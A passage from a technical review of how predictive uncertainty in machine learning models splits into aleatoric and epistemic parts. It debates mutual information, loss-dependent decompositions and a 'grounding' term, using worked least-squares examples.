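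Defenders of the division can fairly reply that extra labels reduce only one of the two terms in the formulas above. Knowing both terms, the firm can tell in advance that labels alone will never bring the variance below σ². It can also work out that unlimited labels beat a sensor that halves the noise variance only where the epistemic variance exceeds the aleatoric variance. For this line the two are equal at x = 15. Between 5 and 15 no number of labels can beat the sensor, while at x = 20 four labels at every input are enough (a variance of 0.0153, against 0.0157 with the sensor). A division that yields such a rule is useful, whatever its parts are called. The sensor also does not show that aleatoric uncertainty is reducible in the defenders' sense, because buying it changes the set-up.

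The rule holds because the model is correct and the noise is known. But if the true function is the slightly bent one, the squared misfit at x = 20 is 1.16, and either purchase would lower the expected squared error there by less than 2%, so the firm should fit a curve instead. It can't identify that option from either term of the variance, so it must already have thought of it, as a possible action or as a resource it could increase.

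### Disagreement over mutual information

Both camps find fault with mutual information, the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty when total uncertainty is measured by entropy. Bickford Smith and colleagues treat it as an estimate of how far predictive entropy would fall after unlimited data. They compared this estimate with the actual fall after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, using two very simple models, one for discrete and one for continuous data, that allow exact Bayesian updating and are certain to recover the truth with enough data. With few observations the estimate could be far off, because the simulated future data came from the model's own beliefs, which were still wrong. They note that in some earlier small-data experiments it would have been more accurate to assume that all the uncertainty would disappear.

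Suppose f(x) is known, but the model gives equal probability to noise standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. The mutual information between the next label and the noise level is about 0.19 nats. Unlimited data would lower the predictive entropy by 0.74 nats if the true value is 0.1 and raise it by 0.36 nats if it is 0.3. The mutual information is the average reduction across the two cases, counting the rise as negative, and matches neither change. Supplying σ² removes this source of error. For the least-squares line with known noise, the mutual information is ½ log(1 + h), which equals the fall in entropy that unlimited labels would bring.

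Mutual information nevertheless works well for choosing which data to label. In active-learning experiments it did better than predictive entropy, although predictive entropy was the better estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that mutual information better reflects how much the model will learn about its weights from the next label, and that this matters more when labels are chosen a few at a time.

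Two of the defenders, Sale and Hüllermeier, had already criticised the measure in a 2023 paper with Wimmer and others, which tested entropy-based measures against a list of desirable properties and found several violations. Alamri and colleagues work through some of these. For a learner who thinks that every probability of heads between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the mutual information is about 0.19 nats. For one who knows only that the probability is 0 or 1, it is 0.69, although the first learner might seem to know less. Shifting a range of candidate probabilities from 0.45–0.85 to 0.3–0.7 lowers the mutual information from 0.030 to 0.027, although the range's width and variance stay the same.

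Sale and colleagues accept these criticisms but keep the distinction. Alamri and colleagues instead see the listed properties as restrictions on the choice of loss, so anyone who wants a measure to ignore such shifts has in effect chosen squared error. They also argue that the formula for mutual information does not make it epistemic, because nothing in the formula refers to learning or new data.

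Whether the better sensor reduces epistemic uncertainty also depends on the loss. Under squared error, it halves the epistemic variance. Under the log loss, the epistemic term is the mutual information ½ log(1 + h), which does not contain σ² and so stays the same. The whole gain of 0.35 nats appears in the noise term.

Work on regression has tried to organise these measures. Many of them follow from proper scoring rules, which are losses that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting its true beliefs. According to Alamri and colleagues, *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the error of a forecast against the true distribution. Because that distribution is unknown, the paper replaces it with Bayesian estimates in every possible arrangement, which recovers many existing measures. Alamri and colleagues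 object that this lists measures without showing which one suits a given problem. Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026) instead check whether the entropy and variance measures for regression satisfy stated properties, continuing the approach of the 2023 paper.

### What a model can know about its own error

All the measures in the last section come from the model's own beliefs. Bickford Smith and colleagues and Alamri and colleagues both warn that such a measure cannot show whether to trust the model, because a model may be certain and wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that, if a model is meant to approximate the test data, its uncertainty is its own best estimate of its expected loss, judged by squared error. The estimate carries no guarantee, because the same beliefs produced both the prediction and the estimate of its error. Bickford Smith and colleagues would keep uncertainty, accuracy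 and the scatter of the data separate, and measure the last two against outside evidence.

Paplhám and colleagues, who include Hüllermeier, are more willing to treat mutual information and the variance of the predictions as estimates of regret, and they test how accurate those estimates are. This fairly reflects what users hope the measures provide, and it makes the claim testable where the truth is known.

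Alamri and colleagues include a comparison with the true distribution in the decomposition. They draw outcomes from the model's own prediction and use them to score the true distribution as if it were the forecast. The expected score splits into three terms. For squared error, these are the squared distance between the average prediction and f(x) (which they call grounding), the variance of the predicted means, and the average predicted noise variance. The last two are the total-variance split. For the three networks in the first worked example, the terms are 0.01, 0.0067 and 0.015.

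Grounding requires the true function f, so it can be calculated only in a benchmark. The scheme therefore suits tests in which the experimenter wrote the function and injected the noise, but its use of "under-confident" can mislead. Alamri and colleagues call a model under-confident if its uncertainty exceeds the scatter of the real outcomes. By that standard the three networks are under-confident because their total variance exceeds σ², even though that variance nearly equals the expected squared error of their average prediction.
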